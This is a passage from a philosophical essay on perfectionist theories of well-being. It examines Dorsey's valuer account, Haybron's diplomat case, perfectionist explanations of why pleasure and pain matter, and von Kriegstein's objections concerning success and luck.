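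A child who will never be able to use language seems to have suffered a serious misfortune, whereas a cat hasn't, even if both are equally content. Comparing individuals with their species does offer a natural explanation, which is that human beings talk and cats don't. A theorist who just lists the use of language as a good has more trouble, because she seems to have to say either that the cat is badly off too or that using language is good only for some creatures, in which case she needs to say why.

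Deafness is a harder case. "Human beings hear" is a natural-historical judgment if anything is, so a deaf woman's ears are defective in Thompson's sense. He could rightly add that this is only a remark about her ears. But the perfectionist needs the further claim that she is worse off, at least in this respect. Suppose she grew up with sign language and has close friends, an interesting job and plenty of conversation. The neo-Aristotelian could say that what matters in human life is conversation, and that hearing is only the usual means to it. That seems sensible. But then we also have to know which parts of the pattern matter for their own sake and which we can replace without loss, and we can't learn that from the fact that human beings hear.

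Nussbaum uses her list of central human capacities to set several thresholds. Someone below the lowest isn't living a human life, even if their parents are human. Her example is children with anencephaly, who lack most of the brain. The higher thresholds mark a fully human life and a good one. Her purpose is partly political, since she wants societies to help people with disabilities cross these higher thresholds, and to aim for their independence as well as their care. Shane Glackin objects that such a norm disrespects the right of communities, such as deaf communities, to set the standards for their own way of life.

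His complaint concerns who should decide, and Nussbaum could answer that nobody has to force a standard on anyone. But there is also the question of whether deafness in fact makes someone's life go worse. To find out, we should surely look at the lives of deaf people and ask them. Knowing what ears do in most human beings gives us a reason to raise the question but doesn't settle it.

### Neanderthals as neighbours

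Thompson accepts that creatures exactly like us that evolved separately on another planet would have a different form of life. He suggests that his fellow neo-Aristotelians should allow that injustice might not be a defect in a Martian. Dorsey finds it hard to believe that our good could depend so much on our species.

In *Prudential Perfectionism*, Dorsey reduces perfectionism to the claim that the good for anything is to flourish as the sort of thing it is, by developing and exercising its characteristic capacities excellently. This doesn't tell us which sort of thing determines its good. Dorsey is a human being, but he is also a philosopher, an omnivore and a Kansas City Royals baseball fan. No perfectionist thinks that his good consists in flourishing as a Royals fan. Dorsey calls the category that determines a creature's good its central axiological category, and complains that Aristotle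 and Hurka assume without argument that ours is "human".

Suppose that the Neanderthals had survived. They couldn't interbreed with humans, but the two species traded, cooperated, learned from each other and formed lasting friendships. They now live side by side in the same modern societies, with no significant difference in intellect or language. Dorsey argues that, according to traditional perfectionism, what is good for a Neanderthal in this world is fundamentally different from what is good for her human neighbour, because one has a Neanderthal nature to fulfil and the other has a human nature. He thinks this is absurd.

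A traditional perfectionist can reply that human and Neanderthal natures could contain nearly all the same capacities, so nearly all the same things would be good for both. Dorsey moves too quickly from two natures to two accounts of the good. But his case is still troublesome if the natures differ slightly. Suppose a capacity for music is essential to humans but only very common among Neanderthals. Two friends, one from each species, learn the cello together, practise equally hard and play equally well. On the traditional view, the playing develops a central capacity only in the human, so it could be good in itself only for the human. That is very hard to believe, and it suggests that something the friends share explains the benefit.

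Dorsey adds a comparison between nomads and settled people. If a human being's good is to flourish as a human, one could equally claim that a nomad's good is to flourish as a nomad, with travel and small mobile communities, while settled people need permanent homes. Dorsey doesn't believe this. His point is that a perfectionist needs a reason to treat the line between species as important and the line between ways of life as unimportant. It doesn't help to say that being human is "more fundamental", since something can be fundamental in biology without being fundamental to a creature's good. (Even with the right category, one could ask why flourishing as a member of it should be good at all, which Gwen Bradford calls the deep problem.)

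### Responsible agents

An obvious alternative is that what matters about us is our reason, whatever species we belong to. David Brink follows T. H. Green in treating the perfectionist's idea of human nature as normative rather than biological. As Brink reads Green, small children and other animals act on their strongest desires and deliberate, if at all, only about how to satisfy them. Responsible agents can distinguish how strong a desire is from how much authority it deserves. For instance, a man who badly wants to shout at his son can step back, ask what would be best on the whole, and act on his answer.

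Dorsey calls this deliberative perfectionism and thinks it improves on the traditional kind. On this view, the Neanderthals and their human neighbours have the same good, as would any rational creatures on other planets. Making fire and having sex in every season no longer pose a problem, because they aren't what makes someone a responsible agent.

But Dorsey applies the same test to this category as to "human". Even if people are responsible agents, and this matters greatly, we still need some reason to think that it determines what is good for them. Responsible agency seems to him particularly suited to a theory of moral responsibility or rational action. Brink and Green add that responsible agents will value their own rational capacities, but Dorsey replies that even if they do, this leaves open whether responsible agency determines what is good for them.

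He may be a little unfair to Brink. On Brink's account, responsible agents can ask what it would be best for them to do, so a description of what they are has to mention their good. But the ability to ask what is best for us doesn't show that exercising this ability is what is best for us. A woman who deliberates wisely about which of two jobs to take benefits mostly from the job and only a little from deliberating well. Responsible agency also seems too narrow to explain all the goods on the usual lists. It can perhaps account for self-control and sensible planning, but it is less clear why it should make friendship or a walk in the hills good for anyone. We could say that these are things a wise person would choose, but we would then want to know why she chooses them.

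George Sher offers a different replacement for the human essence. According to Gilabert, Sher appeals to capacities that are "near-universal and near-inevitable" in human activity. Nearly everyone, for example, has the goals of forming true beliefs and acting for good reasons, and could hardly give them up. Someone who gains knowledge has reached a goal that was always part of her life. Sher can therefore explain the value of knowledge without claiming that every possible human has this goal, so a newborn with no beliefs is not a counterexample.

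Goals also help explain the difference between the two historians who dated their charters with equal skill. The one whose charter was a forgery wanted the right date and didn't get it, so she failed at what she was trying to do. Hurka couldn't say this, because he relied on how well she exercised her capacity.

Sher's account doesn't quite solve the selection problem. Wanting to rank above some other people may be almost as common as wanting true beliefs, and almost as hard to give up. There is also some tension between Sher's two conditions. It makes sense that a goal I can't help having matters to my good, but compulsions are unavoidable too, and few people think it is good in itself for a man with a washing compulsion to wash his hands forty times a day. Sher can exclude the compulsion because most people don't have it, but it is hard to see why what is good for this man should depend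 on what most other people want. And if we exclude it because the goal isn't worth having, we are selecting goals by their value rather than by Sher's conditions.

### Valuers

Dorsey proposes that the category that matters is "valuer", that is, someone who can care about things, be committed to them and be drawn to them. He means prudential valuing in particular, which is valuing something for one's own sake. He might value the preservation of the *Mona Lisa* for its beauty and for our shared heritage, but caring about it well wouldn't by itself make his own life go better. On his view, which he calls evaluative perfectionism, the good for a valuer is to flourish as a valuer.

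Flourishing as a valuer takes several things:

- The person's values must be coherent with one another at any one time. She can still change her mind, as Dorsey did when he gave up wanting to be a professional trombonist and took up philosophy. She may also need to be well informed about what she values.
- If some things are appropriate to value and others aren't, she must value appropriate things. Dorsey doesn't take a position on whether there are facts of this kind.
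- She must actually get what she values, whether or not she brings it about herself.

He then deals with the problem of including too much or too little, which he thinks defeats most attempts to adjust the definition of human nature. Farming and making fire benefit people who value them but not people who don't. A man who wants sex only in winter isn't failing to develop his nature for the rest of the year. Throwing cards into a hat for an afternoon was good for Bertie Wooster because he valued it.

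Killing for fun is different, because some people do value it. If there are facts about what it is appropriate to value, and killing for fun isn't appropriate to value, then the killer doesn't flourish by doing it. If there are no such facts, a killer whose values are coherent and who gets what he wants seems to flourish as a valuer. So the idea of a valuer excludes the trivial traits on Williams's list, but to exclude the vicious one Dorsey needs a separate claim about what it is appropriate to value, and he leaves that question open.

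That claim would also have to meet Dorsey's own restriction that perfectionists can't appeal to facts about what is good for people apart from their flourishing. So a value can't count as appropriate because its object is good for the person in that independent way. But valuing something for my own sake is very close to regarding it as good for me. It would be natural to call this inappropriate when the thing isn't good for me, and Dorsey can't say that without arguing in a circle.

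### Is "valuer" less arbitrary?

Dorsey gives two reasons for thinking that "valuer" passes the test that "human" and "responsible agent" fail. One is that the relevant attitudes are already about the person's own good, since they consist in valuing things for one's own sake. He considers the worry that this uses the idea of well-being to explain well-being. He replies that he is stating the conditions under which something is good for a person, not defining "well-being", and that other theorists can spell out "for one's own sake" without mentioning well-being.

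This reason seems weak even if it isn't circular. Dorsey gets the connection with a person's good by choosing a category whose description mentions that good. Green and Brink could get an equally plain connection by saying that what matters about us is our ability to deliberate about our own good.

Dorsey's other reason is better. Peter Railton argued that what is good for someone must be able to engage him, at least if he were rational and aware, and that any other account gives an "intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Guy Fletcher illustrates this with a theory on which only certain communities, social roles or kinds of work are good for people. Someone whose life contained all of them would count as doing well, even if he loathed every one. Most of us find this hard to accept, and Dorsey concludes that the category that determines our good should involve our capacity to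 care about things.

Railton's argument gives us a reason to prefer "valuer", but it depends on the claim that a person's good has to engage her. Hurka rejects this claim, holding that achievement is good for a pianist who hates playing. Anyone who agrees with him will say that Dorsey's test assumes the claim in dispute. A perfectionist could also accept part of Railton's point by adding an enjoyment condition, as Kraut did, without making valuing central to the theory.

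### How much perfectionism remains

Perfectionists wanted to explain why knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for human beings. On Dorsey's view, these are good for someone only if she values them. Suppose the girl who grows up alone with her cartoons becomes an adult who cares about nothing else, coherently and contentedly, and always has new ones to watch. Kraut could say that her life is going badly because she has never developed her powers. Unless it is inappropriate to care only about cartoons, Dorsey has to say that she is flourishing as a valuer. He could argue that she would care about other things if she knew more, but that would only show how she would flourish with different values.

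The third condition takes Dorsey further from traditional perfectionism. He imagines wanting to hear the last movement of Beethoven's Ninth, and not minding whether he goes to a concert or sits in his chair while his spouse puts on the record. He thinks he flourishes equally either way. This fits the case of the young woman who got into university, since she got what she valued and her equally able rival didn't. But if flourishing can depend on an admissions decision, it is no longer just a matter of developing and exercising a capacity. Dorsey says that surely nobody flourishes as a valuer if what she values never comes about. One could just as well say that the rejected applicant valued the right things in the right way and was unlucky.

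Dorsey anticipates the charge that his theory is too much like the desire theories that perfectionists reject. He replies that valuing something isn't the same as desiring it, and that some ways of valuing may be inappropriate, borrowing Kraut's example of someone who cares about hitting a duck with a rock. He also says that his theory assigns value to the state of flourishing as a valuer, not to each thing a person values. That state is good for a person whatever her attitude to it, so he thinks we can call his view objective.

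Dorsey's distinction between valuing and desiring separates him from simple desire theorists, but some subjectivists, such as Jason Raibley and Valerie Tiberius, already say that well-being consists in fulfilling one's values rather than one's desires. His appeal to inappropriate values would separate him from many of them too, but only if he asserted that there are such values. His reason for calling the view objective would also make desire theories objective, since a desire theorist could say that having one's desires satisfied is good for a person whether or not she also desires to have them satisfied.

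Dorsey says that perfectionists should welcome the resemblance to subjectivism. He thinks that getting what we value is good for us because we are valuers, so his theory still explains our good by what we are. This is a fair reply, and it distinguishes his view from a subjectivism that offers no explanation. But perfectionists first set out to explain something else. Dorsey can explain why learning about the past is good for a historian who cares about it, but not why caring about the past would be better for her than caring about cartoons. If he says that caring about the past is more appropriate, his explanation rests on appropriateness rather than on her being a valuer.

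His theory also doesn't apply to those who can't value anything, such as cats, young infants and some people with severe cognitive impairments. Dorsey says that each of them needs a different category, and suggests "developing valuer" for infants and perhaps "predator" or "domestic animal" for cats. This lets him avoid judging a baby by adult standards, and he admits that the work is unfinished. But Railton's argument is harder to use in choosing these categories, because it concerns what a person would find compelling if he were rational and aware. If "predator" is the right category for cats, Dorsey's theory still needs a reason to choose it over "animal that sleeps sixteen hours a day", and the fact that we are valuers doesn't provide one.

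## Can the theory account for pleasure and pain?

On Dorsey's view, throwing cards into a hat was good for Bertie Wooster because he valued it. Perfectionists who think that a person's good lies in developing her capacities can't give this explanation. They have to find a capacity that Bertie was developing, deny that the game was good for him in itself, or admit that some goods have nothing to do with human nature. Pleasure is so obviously good and pain so obviously bad that a theory of well-being that can't account for them has a serious problem, however well it explains the value of knowledge.

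### The diplomat's sacrifice

Haybron (2007), in *Well-Being and Virtue*, gives a case that is harder for a perfectionist to dismiss as slight than one idle afternoon, because the choice affects years of someone's life. Angela, a 62-year-old British diplomat, can afford to retire early with her husband to a villa in Tuscany. She looks forward to good food, country walks and reading, with friends nearby and her grandchildren in Milan. Then her superiors ask her to take a post in an overseas crisis, where she might help prevent a war. The work would be demanding and often make her angry, but she would take some pleasure in doing it well. She could choose either option without regret. She takes the post for six years, then has five quiet, agreeable years of retirement before dying of a stroke that would have killed her at the same age either way.

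Haybron thinks that Angela would clearly have been better off retiring at 62, because she would have been happier and spent her time doing what she most enjoyed. But the post made much fuller use of her judgment and experience, so a perfectionist seems to have to say that taking it was better for her. The theory therefore ranks her two possible lives in the wrong order, whereas in Bertie's case it leaves out a good.

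Haybron's other example, Frank, is a successful artist who takes in Dennis, the severely disabled son of friends who have died. Frank has to give up most of his social life, his sailing and his jazz, and he turns to duller commercial work to earn a living. Hurka's theory plausibly implies that Frank is worse off, because he uses fewer of his capacities even though he acts admirably. Perfectionists who count moral virtue as part of perfection will find this harder to admit. Angela is a problem even for Hurka, since she makes her sacrifice by using her capacities more.

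A perfectionist could reply that Angela chose the better life. Haybron is willing to grant this, but says that a life can be better, meaning more worth choosing, without being better for the person who lives it. Suppose her superiors took her decision for granted and kept demanding more, with no sign that they knew what she had given up. She would be right to feel insulted. They might owe her thanks for her work even if she had sacrificed nothing, but part of the insult is that they ignore her sacrifice. If taking the post was best for her, it is hard to say what she sacrificed.

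### Is idle pleasure good at all?

Some perfectionists might deny that comfort and amusement are good in themselves. Haybron quotes Hurka's remark in the 1993 book that, to a perfectionist, pleasure and pain can look like "mere biological signals of good and poor functioning", but doubts that this was ever Hurka's considered view. The view is hard to accept if we apply Hooker's test and imagine two afternoons at Bertie's club that differ only in that he enjoys one and is bored throughout the other. If pleasure were only a signal, which afternoon he gets shouldn't matter to Bertie, apart from any later effects.

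Aristotelians often reply that their theory already includes pleasure, because people enjoy exercising their capacities excellently. But as *Problems for Perfectionism* points out, this doesn't help with Angela, because it gives weight to the pleasure she takes in diplomacy, and the case is about the passive comforts of retirement.

Hurka later responded by accepting pleasure as a good in its own right, alongside perfection. He can then say that Bertie's afternoon was good for him, and that Angela gained perfection and lost pleasure when she took the post. Whether she was worse off overall depends on how much each good counts, and an account of human nature doesn't settle that.

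Bradford objects that adding a second principle takes away perfectionism's most attractive feature, its unification of the goods on the list. It also makes it harder for Hurka to criticise list theorists, who can ask why knowledge can't be good without any explanation from human nature if pleasure can. Fletcher (2022), in *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*, thinks anyone who treats the goodness of pleasure as basic has abandoned perfectionism for another type of theory. That seems too strong. A theorist who explains knowledge and achievement by one principle and pleasure by another still explains more than someone who only lists all three.

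### The shape of a whole life

In *Working Hard and Kicking Back* (2009), Antti Kauppinen tries to do without a second principle. According to Bradford, Kauppinen's central idea is that perfection depends partly on which capacities a person has already exercised. He develops this in two ways. On the "star turn" view, each of our capacities should have a period in which it excels and play a supporting role at other times. Angela's practical judgment has had several decades, so it may now be the turn of the capacities she uses with friends and family. On the "animal nature" view, human life has a natural rhythm in which people work hard in their prime and take things more easily in old age.

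Both ideas fit Angela's case better than Bertie's. Dorsey points out that Bertie isn't resting after a life of hard work, and that it is hard to see which excellence gets its star turn when someone throws cards into a hat. Even in Angela's case, the star turn view doesn't clearly give the result we want. Haybron stipulates that the post leaves her some time for friends and family, and she has five years of retirement afterward. So her social capacities get their turn in either life, though a shorter and later one if she takes the post.

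Bradford adds that we should presumably spend time exercising our capacities for pain and sadness as well. Some people might accept that a life without any grief lacks something, but nobody thinks that a man is worse off for never having had a toothache.

### Pursuing pleasure as a capacity

In 2017 Bradford answered that "it is fundamental to our nature to pursue pleasure and avoid pain", so that someone who gets pleasure is exercising a central capacity successfully. Other animals pursue pleasure too, but she doesn't require central capacities to be unique to humans. The capacity has to be for pursuing pleasure, not just for feeling things, because we exercise a capacity for feeling just as much when we are in pain. If the capacity is for seeking pleasure and avoiding pain, then someone in pain is failing to exercise it successfully.

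Bertie was exercising this capacity rather well, since he had gone to his club to escape his aunt's angry telegrams. The proposal also implies that something in Angela's nature would have fared better in Tuscany, but Bradford would still have to show that it outweighs everything she did as a diplomat.

However, people can pursue pleasure well and not get it. Suppose two families plan their holidays with equal care. One has a fortnight of sunshine, while the other has rain and food poisoning. They were equally skilful in pursuing pleasure and trying to avoid pain, just as the two historians with their charters reasoned equally well. If the good lay in exercising the capacity, the holidays would be equally good for them, which is absurd. So Bradford has to give weight to the result as well as the pursuit. People also enjoy things they never pursued, such as the smell of bread from a bakery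 they pass.

### Why pain is harder

The family with food poisoning suffered something bad, beyond missing a pleasant holiday. Perfectionists have trouble explaining why things are bad for people, for two reasons.

One problem for perfectionism is that being in pain exercises a natural capacity. As Fletcher says, a toothache exercises a person's senses as much as a pleasant massage does. If the massage is good because it exercises them, the toothache should be good too. Kraut tries to treat pain as a disorder of the senses, but this doesn't solve the problem. Fletcher compares phantom pain in a lost leg with an equally strong and lasting pain from an injured leg. The first comes from disordered nerves and the second from healthy ones, but they are equally bad to have, so the disorder can't be what makes them bad.

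The other reason is that the obvious opposite of developing a capacity is not developing it, which seems to be only the absence of a good. A person who never learns any history misses something, but she needn't suffer. Kauppinen (2023), in *Telic Perfectionism and the Badness of Pain*, compares someone who can't contemplate the heavens because of a piercing headache with someone who can't because of a blissful massage. Both lose the same contemplation, so if pain were bad only because it interferes with our capacities, the headache would be no worse than the massage.

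Haybron makes a similar point about children with leukaemia. We might have thought that one excellent reason to restore their functioning is to relieve their suffering, not the other way round. Painkillers can also make people function less well, and doctors give them anyway.

### Pain as failure

Bradford takes up these difficulties in *Perfectionist Bads* (2021). She distinguishes a capacity, the activity of using it, and the output of that activity. Theoretical rationality is a capacity, reasoning is the activity, and the output may be knowledge or a false belief. Practical rationality is the capacity to pursue ends, and its output may be achievement or failure. Earlier perfectionists usually placed value only on the activity, whereas Bradford holds that the outputs can also be good or bad in themselves. When someone uses a capacity and gets the wrong kind of output, Bradford calls the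 result a "malfilment" of the capacity, which is different from not using it.

This gives perfectionists a way to distinguish a real evil from a missing good. A stone has no beliefs, so it has no false ones, but the historian who trusted a forged charter does. Bradford can therefore say that the historian is worse off than his colleague, even though the two reasoned equally well. For the same reason, the applicant the university rejected is worse off than her equally able rival.

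Bradford then says that almost everybody has a standing end of feeling good rather than bad. Someone in pain is failing to achieve this end, so his practical rationality is producing the wrong result. This explains why toothache is bad even though his senses are working well, and why pain in a missing leg is bad for the same reason as pain in an injured one. Fletcher considers Bradford's account the most sophisticated perfectionist account of ill-being so far.

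Most people think that pain is bad because it hurts, and Bradford admits that perfectionism "must let go of any aspiration to capture this thought". Her account may also fail to match our judgments about how bad different pains are. Feeling good is a rather simple end, and on Hurka's measure, simple achievements such as flicking a pea into a glass are worth little. If failures work in the same way, failing to avoid an hour of agony might be a minor failure, closer to missing the glass than to ruining a hospital. Bradford could reply that almost all our other plans depend on our not being in agony, or that this failure matters more because the end is nearly universal. But agony seems terrible even for someone with no other plans.

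It is also strange to describe all pain as an output of practical rationality. A woman woken by a leg cramp wasn't pursuing anything while she slept. She does have a standing goal of not feeling bad, which the cramp frustrates, but her reasoning didn't produce the cramp.

Kauppinen's more basic objection is that Bradford's explanation is backwards. People have a self-interested reason to make avoiding pain one of their ends because pain is bad for them, so pain must be bad for them before they adopt that end. He adds that if someone were in terrible pain, it would not be merciful to remove his ability to reason about what to do and leave the pain unchanged.

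### Newborn babies

Fletcher's main objection is that pain is bad for newborn babies, who don't have ends. He thinks that to have an end, a person must be able to think about what she aims at, and it is very unlikely that newborns can think about feeling good. The parts of the brain that adults use to plan and carry out intentions are still highly undeveloped in newborns. But there is good evidence that newborns feel pain. They cry and grimace, their heart rates change, and when something hurts babies less than a week old, their brain activity overlaps a great deal with that of adults in pain.

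Bradford could say that babies have something simpler than an end, such as a wish not to feel bad. But a frustrated wish isn't a failure. Every season Fletcher wants Tottenham Hotspur to win the league, and when they don't, that doesn't show anything is wrong with his capacity for wanting things.

She could also deny that pain is bad for babies, and say that we evolved to believe it is because parents who believe this take better care of their children. Fletcher can't think of an argument against this that doesn't assume what it is meant to prove. But most of us are much surer that pain is bad for babies than of any theory of practical rationality.

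According to Kauppinen, Bradford would answer that different theories of well-being are true of different kinds of creature. Perhaps pain is bad for a baby because of how it feels, and bad for an adult because it frustrates an end. Fletcher finds this implausible. An adult may have additional reasons to mind pain, but if the feeling alone makes pain bad for a baby, it is hard to see why the feeling should stop contributing to its badness as she grows up. In an earlier paper, Bradford herself wanted a single explanation of why pain is bad for all creatures that feel it.

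Kauppinen's own solution is to find an aim in the pain itself. Some philosophers think an unpleasant experience is like a command to end that experience, while others think it presents an injury as bad or directs us to do something about the injury. Kauppinen argues that, on any of these theories, the aim implicit in our capacity for unpleasant experience is that we should have no more such experiences. A baby in pain fails by this standard even though she can't form plans. More intense pain is worse because it is further from meeting the standard.

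This deals with babies, and it gives some role to how pain feels, since an experience that didn't feel unpleasant wouldn't contain the aim. But why is it bad for the baby that this aim goes unmet? If the answer is that she feels awful in the meantime, we seem not to need the aim. Kauppinen replies that the two explanations work at different levels. Breaking a promise is wrong because you promised, but a moral theory can still explain why promises have this importance. That is a fair reply in general, but Fletcher thinks that with pain the perfectionist offers one level of explanation too many, and that pain is bad for us simply because of how it feels.

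### Too wide or too narrow

In *Prudential Perfectionism*, Dorsey uses Bradford's 2017 proposal to illustrate his dilemma that a conception of human nature narrow enough to exclude trivial traits also excludes Bertie's afternoon, while a wider one lets the traits back in. Bradford included the pursuit of pleasure because humans characteristically relate to pleasure and pain by seeking one and avoiding the other. But humans also characteristically relate to sex by having it in every season, so by the same reasoning, doing so should be good for us. Someone who wants sex only in winter would then have a worse life because he was failing to develop his human capacity for having it all year round, apart from any misfortune there might be in having less sex.

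I don't think this example is much of a problem for Bradford. She could borrow Hurka's argument about fire-making, that central capacities have to explain a great deal. The pursuit of pleasure helps to explain why people take holidays, eat pudding, put off going to the dentist and have sex in summer. Having sex in every season explains almost nothing else people do. A man who enjoys sex only in winter and finds other pleasures in summer still pursues pleasure perfectly well.

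The proposal does worse with another of Williams's examples, a man who kills for fun. He is pursuing pleasure and getting it, so a capacity wide enough to include Bertie's afternoon also seems to include his killing. List theorists who think pleasure is good in itself also have to decide what to say about cruel pleasures. But perfectionists hoped human nature would help them distinguish good activities from bad ones, and here it doesn't. If Bradford excluded cruel pleasures because they aren't worth having, she would be selecting by value.

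The dilemma is harder to avoid with pain. Practical rationality, the capacity Bradford proposed in 2021, is too narrow to explain why pain is bad for newborns. Newborns do have the capacity to feel, but a toothache exercises it as much as a massage does. Fletcher concludes that perfectionists need a capacity that every creature in pain has and that goes wrong whenever the creature is in pain. Kauppinen's capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experience may meet both conditions. But he chooses it because he thinks it partly defines who each of us is, not because it belongs to human nature, and he says the same about reason.

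## Is the fit with our judgments discovered or arranged?

Bradford and Kauppinen already knew that pain was bad when they looked for a capacity that would explain why. There is nothing wrong with that, just as there is nothing wrong with a doctor knowing that her patient has a fever before she looks for an infection. But the doctor may find no infection, whereas a perfectionist who can keep redescribing human capacities may never have to give up the search. Kitcher complained that value judgments make an account of human nature circular. They also weaken the evidence for it, because a theory gets less support from matching our beliefs about the good life if someone adjusted it until it matched.

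### The indirect argument

Von Kriegstein distinguishes direct from indirect arguments for perfectionism. A direct argument gives reasons for the Perfection Principle itself. An indirect argument starts from goods that most people agree make a life better, such as knowledge, achievement and friendship. A list theorist accepts each of these separately, but a perfectionist can derive them all from a single principle, and this is supposed to be a reason to believe the principle.

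Recent defenders rely on the indirect argument more than Hurka did. He defended perfectionism directly in the first part of his 1993 book and turned to the value of knowledge only in the second. According to von Kriegstein, Gwen Bradford gives no direct arguments. She says perfectionism is better than its rivals mainly because it provides "a unifying explanation for our good". Fletcher, a list theorist, also sees this as the point in dispute, since perfectionists and list theorists could agree about every item on the list and still disagree about whether anything general explains why those items are on it.

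Suppose you like five restaurants and then learn that they all buy bread from the same baker. You have probably learned something about why you like them. You would have learned much less if a friend had looked for something the five had in common, rejected the baker because one restaurant used a different one, rejected the butcher for a similar reason, and settled on "suppliers of good restaurants". The indirect argument has force only to the extent that perfectionism is like the first case.

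The argument also needs the theory to imply a particular list. Prinzing's version could underlie any of the rival theories of well-being, so perfectionists could use it to explain whichever of them turned out to be true. That flexibility may be attractive, but it means he can't cite the plausibility of one list as evidence for the principle.

### What a repair costs

When a perfectionist theory gives an odd result, its defender can accept the result, concede that some goods have another source, or adjust the theory. Von Kriegstein thinks all three are reasonable for someone who already has good grounds for the Perfection Principle. They are less helpful to someone who believes the principle only because of the list of goods it yields. Accepting an odd result makes the list less plausible, and conceding a second source makes the explanation less unified.

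It is less obvious why adjusting the theory should weaken the argument, since the adjusted theory gives the right answer. Von Kriegstein answers that the indirect argument is meant for people who have not yet made up their minds. If you have no other reason to believe a principle, a false implication is a reason to drop it. You would repair it only if you were already convinced that it had to be true in some form.

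This is a little too strict, since people often improve theories they only half believe. It also matters how easily a theory can be adjusted to fit our judgments. No adjustment would make the principle that the human good consists in being tall yield knowledge and friendship. The Perfection Principle can yield them with some adjustment, and this counts slightly in its favour. But von Kriegstein is right that it counts for much less than a fit that nobody had to arrange.

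### Learning that a silly trait is essential

Dale Dorsey made a stronger version of this complaint in 2010. If philosophers keep trimming the human essence until it contains only properties worth developing, then it is trivial that developing our essence is good. Von Kriegstein reports that Dorsey also claimed we would never change our considered judgments about well-being because of a theory of central human capacities, however convincing the theory.

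If metaphysicians proved that the ability to wiggle one's ears is essential to being human, perhaps because every possible human has at least some trace of it, presumably nobody would try to develop it. But if we really believed that developing our essence is good for us, the proof should make us at least slightly more inclined to value ear-wiggling, even if we ended up rejecting the idea. Hedonism does influence our judgments in this way. People who find it convincing feel some pressure to agree that the amateur sleuth who died content but mistaken lost nothing by being mistaken.

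The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* cites Dorsey's doubt that any account of human nature both gives plausible results and has real explanatory power. The two requirements are in tension in the ear-wiggling case. The plausible response is that ear-wiggling must not belong to the relevant part of our nature. But if we would say this about any trait we didn't value, then we can't be using our idea of human nature to decide which traits to value.

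Dorsey's claim that we would never revise our judgments is probably too strong. A retired accountant who has always thought of exercise as a chore might be struck by the thought that she is an animal with a body but has lived for forty years as though she were only a mind. She might come to think that swimming is good for her in its own right, not just as a way to avoid heart disease. Here a belief about what she is seems to change a belief about her good. But the example involves a trait that most people already think worth developing, and it is hard to think of a similar case with a trait that nobody values.

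### Bradford's reply

Bradford answers Dorsey in *Problems for Perfectionism*. As she describes his objection, perfectionism loses its plausibility because we feel no theoretical pressure to accept its odd implications. She replies by distinguishing the general claim that developing human nature is good from particular conceptions of what human nature contains. If an odd trait follows from one conception, we can blame that conception rather than the general claim. For example, her doubts about uniquely human traits count only against the version of perfectionism that requires the traits to be unique to humans.

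Another possible explanation of why nobody feels pressure to value fire-making is that we are more confident that it isn't central to human nature than we are of any argument that it is. Similarly, if a nutritionist's definition of health implied that people should eat chalk, we would feel no pressure to eat chalk and would still think that health is good.

But the ear-wiggling case stipulates that we are convinced of the conception, and someone who was really convinced that chalk was healthy would eat some. Bradford could reply that we can't properly imagine being convinced that ear-wiggling is central to what we are, and that our indifference to it in the story shows only this. That may be true of ear-wiggling, but it is less plausible for hostility to outsiders, because we can easily imagine psychologists convincing us that such hostility runs very deep.

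Bradford admits that if every possible conception failed, this would be good evidence against the general claim, so she can't keep blaming particular conceptions indefinitely. She also needs a way to reject a conception without simply consulting the list of goods, and it is not clear that she always has one. In a note, she says that the capacity to suffer hypothermia is almost certainly not among the relevant features of human nature, because hypothermia leads to death, which we would expect to conflict with the other features, "seeing as this is a conception of what makes for a good life".

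There may be two reasons to exclude hypothermia from human nature. One is that freezing to death stops a person from doing anything else that humans do, which somebody could accept without any view about what is good. But growing old also gradually stops people from doing most things, and it has a much better claim than hypothermia to be part of human nature. The other reason is that a good life wouldn't include hypothermia. This is true, but it uses a judgment about the good life to choose the conception of human nature that is supposed to ground such judgments.

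### Success and unlucky evidence

All this would matter less if perfectionists got the right answers about their best cases, knowledge and achievement, without adjustment. When Hurka gave up pure perfectionism, he used these two as his examples of goods that human nature still explains. Von Kriegstein's main objection is that human nature doesn't fully explain even these, because both require success, and exercising a capacity doesn't guarantee it.

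The two historians show this for knowledge, since they reasoned equally well but only one of them learned when her charter was written. The objection also applies to Bradford's account of achievement, which rests on good planning and intense effort. Suppose two plant breeders each spend twelve years developing a wheat that resists a particular fungus. They plan equally well and work equally hard. In the month the second breeder's wheat reaches farmers, the fungus mutates and destroys it. She has exercised both capacities as much as the first, but she has achieved far less.

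Perfectionists do not have to ignore luck altogether, as the Stoics are supposed to have done. Von Kriegstein points out that circumstances can prevent people from developing their capacities at all. Someone whom slave-owners force into constant hard labour may have no chance to develop theoretical rationality, and a perfectionist can easily say that this is bad for him. Perfectionists can also say that having more practical rationality to begin with makes people better off. The difficulty concerns only luck in what happens after someone has exercised her capacities.

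The resulting position is still rather odd. If a censor had locked the second historian out of the archive, she would have had less to think about, so the perfectionist could explain why being locked out harmed her. The forger kept her from the truth just as effectively, but because he gave her plenty to think about, the perfectionist can't explain why the forgery harmed her.

### The replies

Von Kriegstein goes through the same three responses again. Conceding a second source of value was reasonable for pleasure, but doing so for knowledge and achievement would come close to giving up perfectionism, because it is unclear what human nature would then explain.

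A perfectionist could instead accept that success adds nothing, as von Kriegstein advises, though he warns that this seriously revises what most people believe. In 1908, for example, the Wright brothers' local newspaper praised their grit, persistence and hard work, but above all their "sterling American quality of compelling success".

The third response is to build success into the theory. Sher suggests that exercising a capacity has value when it is successful, meaning that we reach the capacity's goal. Bradford's later emphasis on a capacity's outputs is similar. Von Kriegstein thinks this is the perfectionists' best hope, but that they still have to show two things.

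They first have to show that the capacities have the right goals, and they can't do so by appealing to the value of those goals. Sher has a good argument that theoretical rationality aims at truth. People can hardly wonder or make conjectures about something without being guided by the question of what is true. But truth is not quite knowledge. A third historian reads a forged charter and reasonably concludes that an abbey acquired its mill in 1190. The forger made up the date, but it happens to be right. Her belief is justified and true, but true only by luck, so most philosophers would say she doesn't know the date. On Sher's account, she has reached the goal of theoretical rationality as surely as the first historian has.

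Bradford avoids this result because she takes the goal to be knowledge, or understanding, or "whatever it is that is the best epistemic state". Epistemic states include believing, knowing and understanding, and the third historian is not in the best one. But Bradford doesn't give a compelling reason why theoretical rationality should aim at the best epistemic state and not just at truth. And since "best" is a value word, the only answer to why the best state is the goal is probably that it is the best.

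Von Kriegstein finds it telling that Bradford describes the opposite of theoretical rationality's goal simply as false belief. If that goal were knowledge, we might expect its opposite to involve more than falsehood. Someone who believes something false because she likes the sound of it is surely further from knowing than someone who believes it after careful research.

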